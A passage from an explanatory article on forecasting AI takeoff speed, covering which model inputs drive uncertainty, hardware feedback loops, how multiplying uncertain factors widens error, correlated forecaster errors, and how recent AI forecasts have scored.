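Tadepalli also calculated which unknown inputs matter most. If an explosion counts as 1 and no explosion as 0, the variance of the outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of draws with an explosion. With p at 49%, the variance is just under the maximum of 0.25.

Suppose someone learns the exact rate of efficiency progress. If it is in the slowest fifth of the range, none of the draws produce an explosion and no uncertainty remains. If it is in the fastest fifth, 85% of the draws do, and the variance falls to about 0.13. On average, learning the rate removes 45% of the variance. Learning all five other inputs but not the rate removes 24%.

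Eliminating the remaining 31% requires knowing both the rate and the other inputs. For example, fast growth in research staff changes the answer only if the efficiency returns are close enough to 1.

These percentages describe uncertainty inside the model. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the analysis can't show how much we would gain by learning whether experiments are a bottleneck. Research is also never fully automated in the model, and an AI with better research taste than any human counts only as an efficiency gain. The AI Futures Project expects that kind of AI to drive the fastest takeoffs. Measuring efficiency progress would be valuable on either view, but it might resolve much less than 45% of the real uncertainty.

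### Feedback through hardware

Tadepalli holds compute fixed because new hardware probably takes too long to matter during a fast explosion. Over a longer period, AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, treats AI as one sector in an economy where progress in each sector can speed up research in others.

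Suppose that AI does both software and hardware research, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power. Doubling all past research then doubles software efficiency r times and computing power h times, where h is the return to hardware research. The workforce doubles r + h times, so the condition for acceleration becomes:

r + h > 1

If r is 0.8, software progress alone would fade. Adding hardware research with an h of 0.4 brings the total to 1.2, and progress accelerates. An explosion is therefore still possible when r is below 1, but if it needs hardware, it would be delayed by the time it takes to build factories. In the AI 2027 scenario, the software explosion takes place in 2027, and robots and factories multiply in 2028 and 2029.

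### Multiplying factors or combining evidence

The 2020 climate assessment reduced the error by combining several estimates of the same number. Takeoff models mostly combine estimates of different numbers, which increases the error.

If three independent estimates of one quantity each have a typical error of s, their average has a typical error of s/√3, because some of the errors cancel. But if a forecast multiplies three different factors, each with an independent logarithmic error of s, the result has a logarithmic error of s√3, because each factor adds its own error.

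| Calculation, if each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|
| Average of three estimates of the same quantity | Factor of 1.5 |
| Product of three different factors | Factor of 3.3 |

Tadepalli's capability returns show the second effect. The most uncertain term in the formula, 1 − σ, varies by a factor of about 6, but the 95% interval for the result spans a factor of 14. The climate assessment's final range was narrower than the range from any single line of evidence. Some of those lines also combined several uncertain parts, such as the six cloud responses, but the assessment could check each line against the others.

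Even when AI forecasters have several estimates of one quantity, they usually have good reason not to claim the smaller error that combining them could give. For efficiency progress, Tadepalli averaged the widths of four published estimates as well as their central values, so the combined estimate is about as uncertain as a typical one of the four. The resulting range falls far short of including one of them, the 9% a year from retrained designs. Picking one of the four at random for each draw instead, with the same weights, would include it. By a rough calculation, this would barely change the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1, because the most heavily weighted estimate is higher than the average.

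The AI Futures Project came closer to the climate method in mid-2026, when it estimated the date of the Automated Coder separately from time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. The agreement is also only about when takeoff starts, not how long it lasts.

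The published takeoff forecasts aren't independent of each other either. Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up draws on interviews by the AI 2027 team, and Forethought and Tadepalli both use the same measurement of progress in computer vision. The forecasts also predict different things.

Independent evidence would have to show how the whole feedback loop behaves without relying on the same list of factors. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early example, because METR looked for acceleration in the company's actual progress. This resembles estimating climate sensitivity from recorded warming and has a similar weakness, since the loop is not yet closed and people still direct the research.

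Researchers could also run a small experiment in which AI agents repeatedly improve the system that trains their successors, with fixed compute and no human help. If each round took less time than the last to produce the same gain, that would be direct evidence of acceleration, though the result might not hold for larger systems.

Historical comparisons could also help narrow the range, but so far they have excluded very little. According to Forethought, Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

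### How recent forecasts have scored

Nobody has been able to score a takeoff forecast, but some forecasts of ordinary AI progress have been scored. A January 2026 review listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found that forecasters had been mostly right about benchmark scores in 2025, but that their accuracy on real-world effects was mixed.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters follow AI closely, reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

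AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its makers estimate that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the pace in their scenario. That comparison runs only to mid-2026, so it does not test the takeoff that the scenario describes later. Their largest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise. It had not risen in the survey they chose to track it, though they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They also expected China to have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, but they have seen no sign of this.

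Forecasters who use the same evidence can also be wrong in the same direction. After seeing the new time-horizon data, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Both now think their previous dates were too late, and averaging those dates would not have corrected the error. Forecasters who agree about takeoff could share an error in the same way.

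It is less clear whether people who underestimated recent progress should now expect a faster takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach a superhuman coder early tend to have faster takeoffs. Among those that reach one in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in AI 2027's median case, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real, because a later takeoff would start with far more compute and might be faster. Recent progress also came with enormous growth in investment, so it is weak evidence of what software could achieve alone.
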